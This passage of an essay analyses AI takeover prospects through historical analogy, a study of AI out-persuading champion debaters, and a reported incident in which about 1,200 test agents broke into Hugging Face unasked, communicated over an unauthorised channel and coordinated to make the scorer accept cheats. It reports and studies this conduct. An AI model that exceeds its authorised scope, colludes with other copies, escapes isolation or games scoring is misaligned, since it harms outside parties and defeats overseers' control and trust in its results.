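| Better equipment | Not at first, except perhaps software |
| Divided opponents | Yes, since countries and companies compete |
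| Epidemic disease | No, it could not count on one arriving at the right time |
| Reinforcements | Yes, as long as it had computers on which to run more copies |
| Opponents who had never heard of anything like it | No, people have written about AI takeovers for decades |

Kokotajlo assumes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that an intelligence advantage might bring the same benefits as experience. The evidence about people is mixed. The Patriot missile operators with high test scores made up for some missing experience, but stranded explorers such as Burke and Wills couldn't work out the local knowledge they lacked by reasoning alone.

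Intelligence can replace experience when a person could work out the answer from what she already knows. It is much less useful when the answer is a fact about the world, such as which plant is dangerous or which ally will switch sides. An AI system could learn many of these facts from books, much as Pizarro benefited from news of Mexico. Practising in simulations could also help, but only if they resembled the real world closely enough. OpenAI Five's long practice didn't prepare it for everything that members of the public tried.

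Kokotajlo adds that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning or experience, his conclusion is even stronger, because an AI system wouldn't need one either. This doesn't follow, because if cunning didn't explain their success, something else did, such as horses, disease or hundreds of thousands of neighbours hostile to the Aztecs. An AI system without those advantages would be worse off than Cortés, however cunning it was.

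He also notes that the conquistadors won while fighting among themselves, and expects AI systems to be at least as good at coordinating. They might be, but if several AI systems competed, people could use one against another, as Tlaxcala used the Spaniards against the Mexica.

### AI against champion debaters

Researchers have measured one ability that matters for power, which is persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

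| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans had good reason to try hard. The debaters included four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

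In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the same charity. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, which suggests that Pfeffer's worry about very clever people doesn't apply to AI systems.

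Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI beat the coached debaters because it wrote more and faster, rather than because it was more intelligent. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead disappeared.

The likely reason is that the unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, while the restricted one made only about 12. Across groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at telling accurate claims from false ones. The AI may therefore have won mainly by making more claims, as an army may win by having more soldiers.

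Ability mattered too. Producing 37 relevant claims takes a lot of knowledge, and speed without knowledge wouldn't persuade many people. Even at human speed, the AI system tied with some of the best debaters in the world. But the experiment gives no sign that the system had any persuasive ability besides speed that skilled humans can't match. It also shows that humans hadn't reached the limit of what is possible in a text conversation, so persuasion of this kind isn't yet like checkers.

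Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own self-interest, and this hasn't been disproved, at least for now. Getting people to give a few pence to charity is a weak test, because most donors are probably happy to give even though it costs them something. Talking a guard into opening a prison would be a much better test.

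The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to talk to a stranger for money, typically for about 14 minutes. A would-be ruler would have to reach millions of people who hadn't agreed to listen, and keep persuading them.

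Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI's ability might give power to the people who control it rather than to the AI. A campaign that can afford the best system might beat its rivals, or the company that builds the system might decide which positions it will argue for.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had asked them to attack it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated through an unauthorised channel. They coordinated for days on ways to make the scoring program accept cheats. One of the investigators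 called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence.

The agents' ability clearly mattered, because systems that couldn't write software or follow a plan for several days would not have managed this, even in large numbers. But this is evidence of a specific skill that developers train their systems heavily for, so we can infer little from it about whether the same agents could win an election or command an army.

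A large number of agents can make up for a lack of individual ability. Suppose each agent has only a 0.5% chance of finding a weakness, independently of the others. A single agent will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 succeeds is 99.8%. If the agents can communicate, the one that succeeds can tell the rest. The real agents were probably less independent than this, because similar systems tend to try similar things.

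Weak safeguards mattered too. The agents should not have been able to talk to one another or reach an outside company. Getting past weak safeguards doesn't show that they could defeat strong ones, though finding the weaknesses may have taken some skill.

We can't say what percentage of the outcome each cause explains, because the attack may have needed all of them. But ability may explain why these agents got in when weaker ones would have failed, and the safeguards may explain why the attack happened in this test rather than in a better-protected one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants inquiries into such incidents to establish which safeguards were active, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour.

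Researchers could then repeat the test in a sealed simulation and change one thing at a time. They could run a single agent instead of 1,200, use 1,200 weaker agents, or block all communication. If a single strong agent still got in and the 1,200 weaker ones did not, ability would be the better explanation.

The intrusion shows that AI systems can sometimes get access without anyone giving them authority, which makes Patel's argument less reassuring. But the agents gained only temporary access to some computers. People still controlled the machines the agents ran on and could turn them off.
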